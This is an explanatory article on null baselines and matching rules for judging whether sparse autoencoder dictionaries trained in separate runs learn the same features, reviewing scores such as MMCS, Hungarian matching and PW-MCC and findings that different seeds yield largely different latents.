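# Null Baselines for Judging Agreement Between Feature Dictionaries Learned in Separate Runs

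## Learned dictionaries and why a chance level is needed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, call that list a dictionary. They label its entries, watch which ones switch on for a given text, and alter some of them to see how the larger network's behaviour changes. Training an SAE involves random choices, so a second run yields a second dictionary, which raises the question of whether both runs found the same things. This is hard to judge, partly because two long lists of directions always agree to some extent by chance. A measured agreement score therefore has to be compared with a null baseline, which is the score to expect when the two dictionaries share nothing of the kind being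 tested.

### What an SAE computes

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. The vector's length, *d*, depends on the model. It is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B.

The individual numbers in an activation vector **x** seldom mean much by themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, spread over many neurons, and only a few features are present at once. **x** would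 then be roughly a weighted sum of these directions, with most of the weights at zero.

An SAE tries to recover both the directions and the weights. The standard version has an encoder and a decoder, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

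ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The vector *z* has *n* entries, usually many more than *d*. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried dictionaries of up to 16 million entries on GPT-4.

Row *i* of the encoder and column *i* of the decoder make up one latent. The encoder row determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. A feature is the property of the model or its inputs that researchers take a latent to stand for. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes latents from features. The distinction matters here because two runs could represent one feature with quite different latents.

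Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the activations in *z*, weighted by the constant λ.

What one really wants to limit is the number of active latents, and the L1 penalty does this only indirectly, by charging for their size. Suppose a single latent is active, its direction is exactly right and its true strength is *a*. The loss is then (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2 (or at zero, if *a* is below λ/2). So the latent comes out too weak even when the SAE has found the right direction. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to drop the penalty altogether. Their alternative, the TopK SAE, keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero:

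$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

Here the researcher simply chooses the number of active latents, often a few dozen.

TopK has two drawbacks. It gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a variant, BatchTopK, that fixes only the average number per token over a batch. TopK also has a hard cutoff, so a small change can take a latent's contribution from zero to close to the cutoff value. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers and found that zeroing one latent in the earlier layer changed which latents the later SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases.

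Neither loss includes a term for interpretability or for consistency across runs. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every direction in the space. Its dictionary would carry no information about the model. Good reconstruction alone is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary captures real structure. Repeatability looks like a better test, if it can be measured.

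### Why identical dictionaries can look different

Nothing in these equations ties a latent to its number. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, make the point with a thought experiment. Take a trained SAE, shuffle the rows of its encoder, and rearrange the columns of its decoder to match. If *P* is the matrix that does the shuffling, the new activations are *Pz* and the new decoder is *W*<sub>dec</sub>*P*ᵀ, so the reconstruction is

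$$W_{dec}P^{\top}Pz = W_{dec}\,z,$$

exactly as before. The loss is the same too, which means that training has no reason to prefer one order over another. An SAE with *n* latents has *n*! equivalent versions.

If we compare the original with its shuffled copy by position, latent 1 with latent 1 and so on, the two will look different even though they are the same in every respect that matters. The usual measure is the cosine between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and its average would be low, often near zero. A sensible comparison must therefore first match each latent in one dictionary to its counterpart in the other. The matching rules covered in the next section all involve searching thousands of candidates for a good partner, and a search that large will find some similarity even between unrelated dictionaries.

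In a ReLU SAE, doubling the input to a latent's ReLU and halving its decoder column also leaves the output unchanged. The usual training recipe removes this freedom to rescale by holding every decoder column at unit length. This constraint also prevents training from driving the L1 penalty towards zero by shrinking *z* and lengthening the columns to compensate.

Some latents stop firing during training. These dead latents no longer affect the reconstruction, so they get little training signal to revive them. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Bricken and colleagues instead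 periodically reset silent units to respond to data that the SAE represented badly.

The definition of a dead latent varies widely between studies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applies its own rescue term to any latent that stays inactive for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, about a sixtieth of the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues require. A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so a score that compares runs by direction alone will count it, even though that direction may be little more than a leftover from the run's initialization.

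### Three kinds of separate run

"Trained separately" can mean several things, and a score from one setting says little about another.

In the narrowest case, researchers train a second SAE on the same layer of the same model and change only the seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. Paulo and Belrose did this, training both SAEs on the same data in the same order so that only the initial weights differed. Data order is also a source of randomness. Li trained eight runs, six with different initial weights and two with the same initial weights but different data orders, so the two effects can be measured separately.

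A second SAE may also differ in width or training data while the underlying model stays the same. The decoder directions of both SAEs still lie in the same space, so cosines still make sense, but if the widths differ, some latents in the larger dictionary will have no partner of their own. A wider SAE may use several latents for what a narrower one represents with one. Sometimes a specific latent absorbs part of a general one. For example, a latent for the word "lion" can keep a latent for "starts with the letter L" from firing where it should. Disagreement between SAEs of different widths may therefore reflect a difference in granularity rather than a failure to find the same feature.

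When two SAEs are trained on different models, the cosine between their decoder directions is meaningless without a map between the two activation spaces. The activation vectors may differ in length, and even when they don't, the tenth number in one model has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. Researchers can instead compare when latents fire on the same text, but this changes both what counts as agreement and the chance level.

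### Agreement by chance

Suppose a researcher takes one latent, searches a second dictionary for the closest direction, and finds a cosine of 0.3. In 128 dimensions, chance alone can explain this, because the best match among about four thousand random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.3. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match among the same number of random directions is only about 0.06, so 0.3 is far above what chance would produce. The chance level falls because two random directions are usually closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions. A later section gives the calculation.

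Two latents can agree more than chance predicts and still be quite different. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, but it is an angle of about 73 degrees, which is too wide to call the two latents the same. Exceeding the baseline shows only that there is some agreement to explain.

Reporting a baseline of this sort takes little effort. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, matches the dictionaries from three seeds and reports their average cosine similarity alongside the average for two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size.

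Random directions may be too weak a baseline, however. Real activation vectors are unevenly distributed, and two dictionaries fitted to the same activations will both lean towards the denser regions. They could therefore agree much more than a random pair without having any specific feature in common. So "share nothing" needs a definition. It could mean that the dictionaries have nothing at all in common, nothing beyond the overall shape of the data, or nothing beyond what the training recipe would produce on any network, even an untrained one. Each meaning gives a different null baseline, and the same score can exceed one but not another.

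### What rests on the answer

Work that relies on one dictionary may fail when someone retrains the SAE. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that even the routine work of labelling latents has to start again if the same latents do not reappear.

Differences between runs put explanations at risk, including attribution graphs, which map how latents in one layer influence latents in the next. Researchers read these graphs as accounts of how a model reaches an output. Li tested how much of a graph survives a change of seed, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pairing latents one to one scored 0.22. Rewriting each direction as a combination of a few directions from the other run scored 0.57 and beat random maps and shuffled controls on every pair of runs. A good part of the explanation seems to survive, but not latent by latent, which is how people normally read these graphs.

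The seed can also affect steering, which means changing a model's output by shifting its activations along a chosen direction. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests 15 dictionaries for steering. All 15 beat a random control, but only two beat the simple difference between two average activations. Changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 points, more than the effect in question. The test covers one target in one unusual model, but it shows that a steering result from a single seed can be misleading.

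Repeatability also matters for safety checks. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a full list of a model's features might let researchers verify that "a model will never lie". A list that changes with the seed cannot support a claim that something is absent, because the missing latent might turn up in another run. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call repeatability a "bare minimum" for steering, interpretability and oversight. They also prove that a repeatable dictionary is not sufficient, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same input.

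Some researchers no longer aim for a complete list of features. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from fully decomposing models towards nearer-term safety work, including monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. If such a monitor relies on particular latents, retraining the SAE raises the same problem.

### Four views and five disputed points

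Researchers have drawn four broad conclusions about separate runs, and they are not all incompatible.

- Runs differ: Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds shared only 42% of latents on the small open model Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, and they regard a dictionary as one useful way among many of cutting up the space.
- Runs can be made consistent: Song and colleagues reached an average matched similarity of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, and argue that the right architecture and training can deliver repeatable features.
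- Runs share subspaces only, at least for the latents that fail to reappear: Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents span much the same region of activation space from seed to seed, while the individual directions within it change.
- Features recur across models: Bricken and colleagues took their results on universality as a sign that features have "some existence beyond individual models", and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) takes up the question for larger ones.

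Choosing among these views depends on five points that remain in dispute.

- How high a score do random directions reach, given the dimension, the dictionary size and the matching rule?
- Should the comparison be with random directions at all, or with shuffled or rotated versions of the real data and dictionaries, which keep more of their structure?
- How much of the agreement, and of an SAE's apparent quality, would remain in a trained control, given that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds only modest gaps on several measures between ordinary SAEs and ones with frozen random parts?
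- Are the runs really independent when they share their data, the order of that data or even their initial weights?
- Do matched directions do the same thing, when Suvorikova and colleagues can construct latents with identical decoder directions that never fire together?

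## How two dictionaries are matched and scored

Every agreement score depends on three choices. The first is a measure of how similar two latents are, usually the cosine between their decoder directions. The second is a rule for matching each latent to a partner in the other dictionary. The third is a way to combine thousands of similarities into one number, either by averaging them or by counting how many exceed a threshold. Changing any of these choices can change the score for the same two dictionaries.

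### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

Two dictionaries, A and B, each have *n* latents with decoder directions of unit length. The cosine between latent *i* of A and latent *j* of B is then the dot product of their directions, *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> · *b*<sub>*j*</sub>. These cosines form a matrix with one row for each latent in A and one column for each latent in B. For *n* = 32,768, the matrix has about a billion entries.

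The simplest rule takes the largest entry in each row. This is the latent's max cosine, and its average over all rows is the mean max cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} S_{ij}.$$

MMCS comes from experiments in which the true features were known. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* built a toy dataset from such features to see whether an SAE could recover them, and *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* used MMCS to score the recovered features against the true ones. When both dictionaries are learned, neither is the ground truth, and the direction of the comparison matters. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points out that searching a 768-latent dictionary for the closest match to each latent in a 1,536-latent one gives 1,536 maximum cosine similarities, while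 the reverse search gives 768 different ones.

Max cosine is a many-to-one rule, because several latents in A may have the same nearest neighbour in B. The main alternative is a one-to-one rule, under which each latent in B can serve as a partner only once. Among all *n*! ways of pairing the two dictionaries, one looks for the pairing π with the highest total:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{i\,\pi(i)}.$$

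The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying them all. A small example shows how the two rules can disagree.

| | *b*<sub>1</sub> | *b*<sub>2</sub> | *b*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*<sub>1</sub> | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *a*<sub>2</sub> | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *a*<sub>3</sub> | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> with *b*<sub>1</sub>, and *a*<sub>3</sub> with *b*<sub>3</sub>. The MMCS is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.733. Matching from B to A instead uses the column maxima, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.667.

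Under a one-to-one rule, only one of *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> can be matched to *b*<sub>1</sub>. If *b*<sub>1</sub> goes to *a*<sub>1</sub>, the closer of the two, *a*<sub>2</sub> is left with a partner at 0.2, and the best total is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.6. If *b*<sub>1</sub> goes to *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> is matched to *b*<sub>2</sub>, the total is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.9, the highest of all six pairings. The Hungarian score is therefore 1.9/3 ≈ 0.633, and the matching excludes the closest pair in the matrix, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub>.

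The Hungarian score can never exceed the MMCS, since it maximises the same sum under an extra constraint. *Convergent Learning* (2015) makes this point and compares the two rules on units from separately trained image networks. Both rules gave the same partner for most units, especially the well-matched ones.

SAE studies report similar results. Paulo and Belrose use Hungarian matching, but labelling latents by max cosine instead left the fraction counted as shared between two seeds essentially unchanged. The vast majority of latents had the same cosine under both rules. Where max cosine was higher, Hungarian matching had paired the nearest neighbour with another latent, as it does with *b*<sub>1</sub> in the example. Gerasimov and colleagues used max cosine and checked it against Hungarian matching. The two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978 (the number of latents in both sets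 divided by the number in either).

There is a geometric reason to expect this. If two latents in A each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same latent in B, they are at most 52 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is at least 0.62. Latents in A can therefore compete strongly for a close partner only if they resemble one another. Both checks compared SAEs of equal width, and the choice of rule could matter more in a dictionary with many near-copies.

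Near-copies can also inflate a one-to-one score. If both runs learn five copies of the same direction, the copies match each other and one shared direction counts as five matches. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond SAEs* while testing a new way of training dictionaries. Without a penalty on similar latents that fire together, 41% of the latents in a dictionary for the vision model CLIP could be removed as duplicates at a cosine threshold of 0.6. Removing them lowered the average matched cosine between seeds from 0.85 to 0.78. On Pythia 160M, 29% could be removed, and the average fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

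The two rules also differ in how much time and memory they need. Max cosine needs one pass over the matrix, which it can process a block at a time. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of *n*, so doubling the width makes it take eight times as long. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in a blog post that matching two SAEs of 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Gerasimov and colleagues, who compare each latent with 95 other runs, cite the computation required as one reason for choosing the many-to-one rule.

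If two dictionaries have different widths, a one-to-one rule leaves some latents unpaired, while a many-to-one rule gives every latent a partner. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which can divide one latent's weight among several partners.

### PW-MCC and the sign of a direction

Song and colleagues propose a one-to-one score as a standard measure of consistency, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

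$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|_2\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|_2}.$$

Dividing by the lengths turns each inner product into a cosine, so PW-MCC is the Hungarian score computed with the absolute values of the cosines. Two directions that point exactly opposite ways therefore count as a perfect match. In the 3-by-3 example all the cosines are positive, so PW-MCC equals the Hungarian score, 0.633. If *b*<sub>3</sub> pointed the other way, PW-MCC would stay at 0.633, while the best signed pairing would drop to 0.30.

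Song and colleagues took PW-MCC from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. The sign of a recovered signal is arbitrary there, because flipping the signs of both the signal and its mixing weight leaves the data unchanged. The same is true of an SAE whose activations can be negative, such as iSAE, one of the variants Choi and colleagues tested. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, activations are never negative, so a latent that adds a direction and one that subtracts it have opposite effects, but PW-MCC would score them as identical. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign, so their average alignment is not quite the same quantity as PW-MCC.

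Choi and colleagues also report an "MCC", but theirs is the mean *coefficient* correlation, which compares when matched latents fire, not their directions. Their decoder cosine similarity (DCS) is closer to PW-MCC.

### Matching by activation

Two latents can also count as similar if they fire on the same inputs. Run both SAEs on the same text, and let *u*<sub>*t*</sub> and *v*<sub>*t*</sub> be the activations of the two latents on token *t*. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the ordinary Pearson correlation,

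$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2}},$$

where *ū* and *v̄* are the averages over all tokens, including those on which the latents are silent. Suvorikova and colleagues leave the averages out:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[uv]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u^2]\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}}.$$

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) also uses this second form, under the name code cosine. The two formulas give nearly the same score for latents that rarely fire, but different scores for latents that fire often. Suppose two latents each fire at strength 1 on a random half of all tokens, independently of each other. Their Pearson correlation is 0, but they fire together on a quarter of the tokens, so their uncentred score is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If each fires on one token in a hundred, the uncentred score is 0.01. The chance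 level of an activation score therefore depends on the formula and on how often the latents fire.

Either matching rule can be applied to a matrix of correlations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses a variant that first discards every pair below a threshold, then finds the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs among the rest. This can give a different count from Hungarian matching. For example, say the threshold is 0.7, and two latents in each dictionary can be paired in two ways, one with similarities of 0.95 and 0.50 and the other with 0.72 and 0.72. Hungarian matching selects the first pairing because its total is higher (1.45 against 1.44), so only one pair is above the threshold, while the threshold-first method finds two.

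Matching on activations requires running both SAEs over a large sample of text, and the result depends on which text is used. But it also works for SAEs trained on different models, and it allows a check on fresh data. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) chooses each unit's best-correlated partner on one set of inputs and computes the score on another, so partners that looked good only through sampling luck lose their advantage. A cosine between two fixed decoder directions can't be checked this way because it isn't computed from a sample of inputs.

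Whether latents are matched by direction or by activations seems to matter little. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found the two measures highly correlated for similar latents, and preferred decoder cosine because it takes much less compute. Choi and colleagues ran a fuller test on CLIP, with seven training methods and three seeds each. They matched the dictionaries once by decoder cosine and once by activation footprint, meaning a latent's average activation on each of 50,000 images. The choice of matching changed the ranking of the seven methods only when the score was decoder cosine, and then only by swapping second and third place.

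The choice matters much more for the score itself. In the same experiment, an SAE that selects its latents one at a time (MP-SAE) ranked second of seven on decoder cosine (0.694) but sixth on activation correlation (0.276). An ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.558 on decoder cosine and 0.499 on activation correlation. Which method counts as "more consistent" can therefore depend on whether one compares decoder directions or activations.

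### Counting the latents that recur

An average measures how close matched latents are overall. Someone who has labelled the latents in one dictionary would rather know how many of them reappear in the other, which requires a similarity cutoff.

Paulo and Belrose run Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. A latent is *shared* if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7, and an *orphan* otherwise. The encoder condition is useful because it makes the comparison depend on when a latent fires as well as the direction it writes.

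The 0.7 cutoff is empirical. On a pair of 32,768-latent SAEs, the average cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they did not. According to EleutherAI's post, a cutoff of 0.7 excludes more than 99% of the latents on which the matchings disagree. That is a sensible reason to use 0.7, but it doesn't show that two latents above the cutoff are the same feature. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

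Dropping the cutoff and requiring only that the two matchings agree is a far weaker test. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, for each of three language models. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, encoder and decoder matching chose the same partner for 66.6% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, but only 2.2% were shared at the 0.7 cutoff, and the average matched decoder cosine was 0.454. With 50 million tokens, agreement between the matchings rose to 83.5% and the share of latents passing the cutoff test rose to 28.9%. The other two models, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, showed a similar gap.

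The gap makes sense, because both matchings can pick the same partner even when it is a poor match. In one low-cosine pair from a ReLU SAE, the first latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to LaTeX code and variable subscripts. The two matchings are also not independent tests. If every encoder row were identical to its decoder column, they would agree on 100% of latents, even for two unrelated dictionaries. These percentages also call for caution because the runs probably began from the same initial weights. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position in both SAEs (latent 2782 with latent 2782, and 1507 with 1507), which would be very unlikely with separate random starts.

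A comparison of two runs also leaves open what would happen in a third. If half the latents are shared, it may be that half of them always recur and half never do, or that each has an even chance every time. Gerasimov and colleagues separate these possibilities by training *N* + 1 SAEs that differ only in their seed. They choose one as the anchor and, for each of its latents, count the other runs that contain a close enough direction:

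$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge \theta\Big\}.$$

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(0)</sup> is the decoder direction of latent *i* in the anchor, *e*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(*k*)</sup> is that of latent *j* in run *k*, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the latent's reappearance probability, the chance that a new run will contain a similar latent. The main experiment uses *N* = 95 and θ = 0.7. A latent is *stable* if its estimate is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and *unstable* if its estimate is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four). With 95 runs, the standard error of an estimate is at most about 0.05.

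In that experiment, most latents fell near one end or the other. The definition uses only decoder directions, so a latent can count as stable even if its encoder does not match across runs. "Stable" requires a match in more runs than "shared" does, but less of the latent has to match.

### When an average and a count disagree

The average matched cosine and the share of latents above a cutoff can rank pairs of dictionaries differently for consistency. Suppose every latent in one pair has a matched cosine of 0.65. The average is 0.65, and no latent passes a cutoff of 0.7. In another pair, half the latents match at 0.95 and half at 0.25. The average is only 0.60, but half the latents pass.

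This happens with real SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained small SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared three seeds for each of several recipes. Some recipes add an L2 penalty, a charge on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Others use a tied start, in which the decoder begins as the transpose of the encoder, together with decoder columns of unit length. Three of the recipes come out in a different order on each measure:

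| Recipe | Mean max cosine | Max cosine above 0.7 | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied start, L2 penalty | 0.506 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Tied start, no penalty | 0.478 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Tied start, L2 penalty | 0.386 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

The first recipe scores highest on the average, the second on the simple count and the third on the strict one. In the second row, nearly half the latents have a close decoder direction in the other run, but hardly any are shared, so the loss must come from the encoder rows or from competition for partners. The percentages also depend on the denominator. If one counts only latents whose own encoder and decoder still point in roughly the same direction, the 12.5% in the last row becomes 22.5%.

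An average is especially hard to interpret when the similarities form two clusters, because it falls between them, where there are few latents. *Sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* discusses max cosines with one peak near 0.3 and another near 1, and Paulo and Belrose also found two peaks. A cutoff between the peaks describes such similarities more clearly, and its exact position matters less the emptier the gap is. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cutoff, θ, for several types of SAE. Raising it always produced fewer stable latents and more unstable ones, but the order of the SAE types stayed the same.

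### Picking the best of many candidates

Searching for the best partner raises the score even when the dictionaries are unrelated. For example, if the cosine between any two unrelated latents is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, a partner chosen at random scores 0 on average. The best of three candidates scores +0.1 unless all three are negative, which has a probability of one in eight, so the average rises to 0.075. With ten candidates, it rises to 0.0998. Taking absolute values, as PW-MCC does, gives 0.1 even without a search.

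One-to-one matching reduces the effect, because two latents can't share a partner that happens to match well by chance, but it doesn't remove it. The Hungarian algorithm still chooses the best of *n*! pairings, and it gives every latent a partner even when no good one exists.

The results from Choi and colleagues show that matching raises the score it maximises. For all seven methods, decoder cosine was 0.01 to 0.08 higher when they matched features by decoder cosine than when they matched by footprint, and footprint similarity was higher when they matched by footprint. Activation correlation, which neither matching maximised, barely changed for most methods.

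A strict cutoff filters out chance matches, at least those with random directions, which almost never reach a cosine of 0.7 in several hundred dimensions. MMCS and PW-MCC don't filter them out, because they average every latent's best cosine, however low. *Sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* found that the latents in the lower peak, near 0.3, had the same distribution of max cosines as random vectors. These cosines still count toward the average as partial agreement.

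## The view that separate runs learn different features

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization and found that most of the latents differed. Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would list all of a model's features. That hope assumes that the model has one correct decomposition and that training finds it, in which case the initialization should make little difference.

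### From two seeds to nine

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training corpus in the same order, which if anything should favour agreement. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a pair of SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

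An earlier blog post from EleutherAI gives 53% for what appears to be the same set-up and definition of a shared latent. The conference paper doesn't explain the change, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the finding that about half the latents have no close counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and counted the latents in each that had no counterpart in any of the others. With nine runs, this was still about 35%, or about 11,500 latents in a dictionary of this size. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a counterpart in each new run, the share with no counterpart in eight other runs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. The actual share is about 27 times that, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

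The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of runs grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many runs were added. That is a long extrapolation from nine SAEs, especially since the points on the curve come from overlapping combinations of the same nine.

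### Hits and misses

The cosine similarities between matched latents form two humps. Paulo and Belrose call the pairs in the upper hump hits and those in the lower hump misses. The encoder and decoder similarities are strongly correlated, so a latent whose encoder vector has a poor match usually has a poor match for its decoder vector too. Hits tend to fire in similar contexts and have similar explanations, while the two latents in a miss are usually unrelated and are paired only because Hungarian matching assigns every latent a partner.

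If every direction had drifted a little between runs, one would expect a single broad hump, and the shared fraction would depend mostly on the cutoff. Two humps suggest that a run usually either finds a particular direction or misses it entirely.

Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function, which is nonconvex and so has many local optima, solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. Two runs that start in different places can end at different optima. They suggest that TopK's hard cutoff may make this worse. They also admit that one might have expected different optima to share more features than these did.

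### Orphans with good explanations

To check whether the orphans were junk, Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text that activated it. The language model then received the explanation and 200 new sequences, half of which activated the latent, and had to tell which ones did. Guessing would score 0.5. The average explanation scored 0.72, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

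Latents that recurred in more seeds had higher explanation scores on average, but a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE also scored well. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases (0.865). Its matched partner in the other run, at a cosine of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words (0.56). Another latent responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text (0.91), while its partner, at a cosine of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words (0.46). By contrast, in a close pair with a cosine of 0.97, both latents responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often" (0.94 and 0.99).

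For their poorly matched examples, Paulo and Belrose deliberately looked for extreme pairs, with a high score in the first SAE and a low one in the second. These examples show that interpretable orphans exist, but not how common they are. A good explanation also doesn't establish that the model uses the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that automatic interpretation can give plausible explanations even in random settings. The second SAE may also use several latents together to handle Supreme Court citations, which a one-to-one comparison would miss.

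### What makes runs agree more or less

Paulo and Belrose varied the training recipe to see what affects the overlap.

- **Width:** larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents.
- **Active latents:** raising *k* in a TopK SAE also lowers the overlap.
- **Training time:** longer training raises it.
- **Architecture:** on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs (a variant that decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) overlap more than TopK SAEs when trained with an L1 penalty. The difference between ReLU and TopK remains when both have the same level of sparsity.
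- **Layer:** overlap is fairly constant through the middle of the model and lower in the early layers and the last one.

Paulo and Belrose conclude from the effect of width that SAEs seem to "diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". One might expect larger SAEs to agree more if they were closing in on a fixed list of features, so this finding is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the hope that scale will solve the problem.

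A far smaller dictionary fits the same pattern. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with just 15 latents to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of the latents (14 of 15) had a match with a cosine above 0.7. The paper contrasts this with the 30% for Llama, but the paper's test is looser because it doesn't require separate encoder and decoder matchings to agree.

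One possible cause is feature absorption, as in the earlier example of "lion" and words beginning with L. Different seeds might absorb different features. EleutherAI favoured this explanation at first, because some orphans fire more often than latents that recur in every run. Paulo and Belrose later doubted that it is the main cause, because absorption gets worse with longer training while agreement between seeds improves. They also found no sign of absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test was not designed for feed-forward layers.

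Some of the disagreement may also come from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between seeds was still no better than between random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, the mean max cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly finds that reconstruction can look finished while decoder similarity is within 1.5% of what random directions would give.

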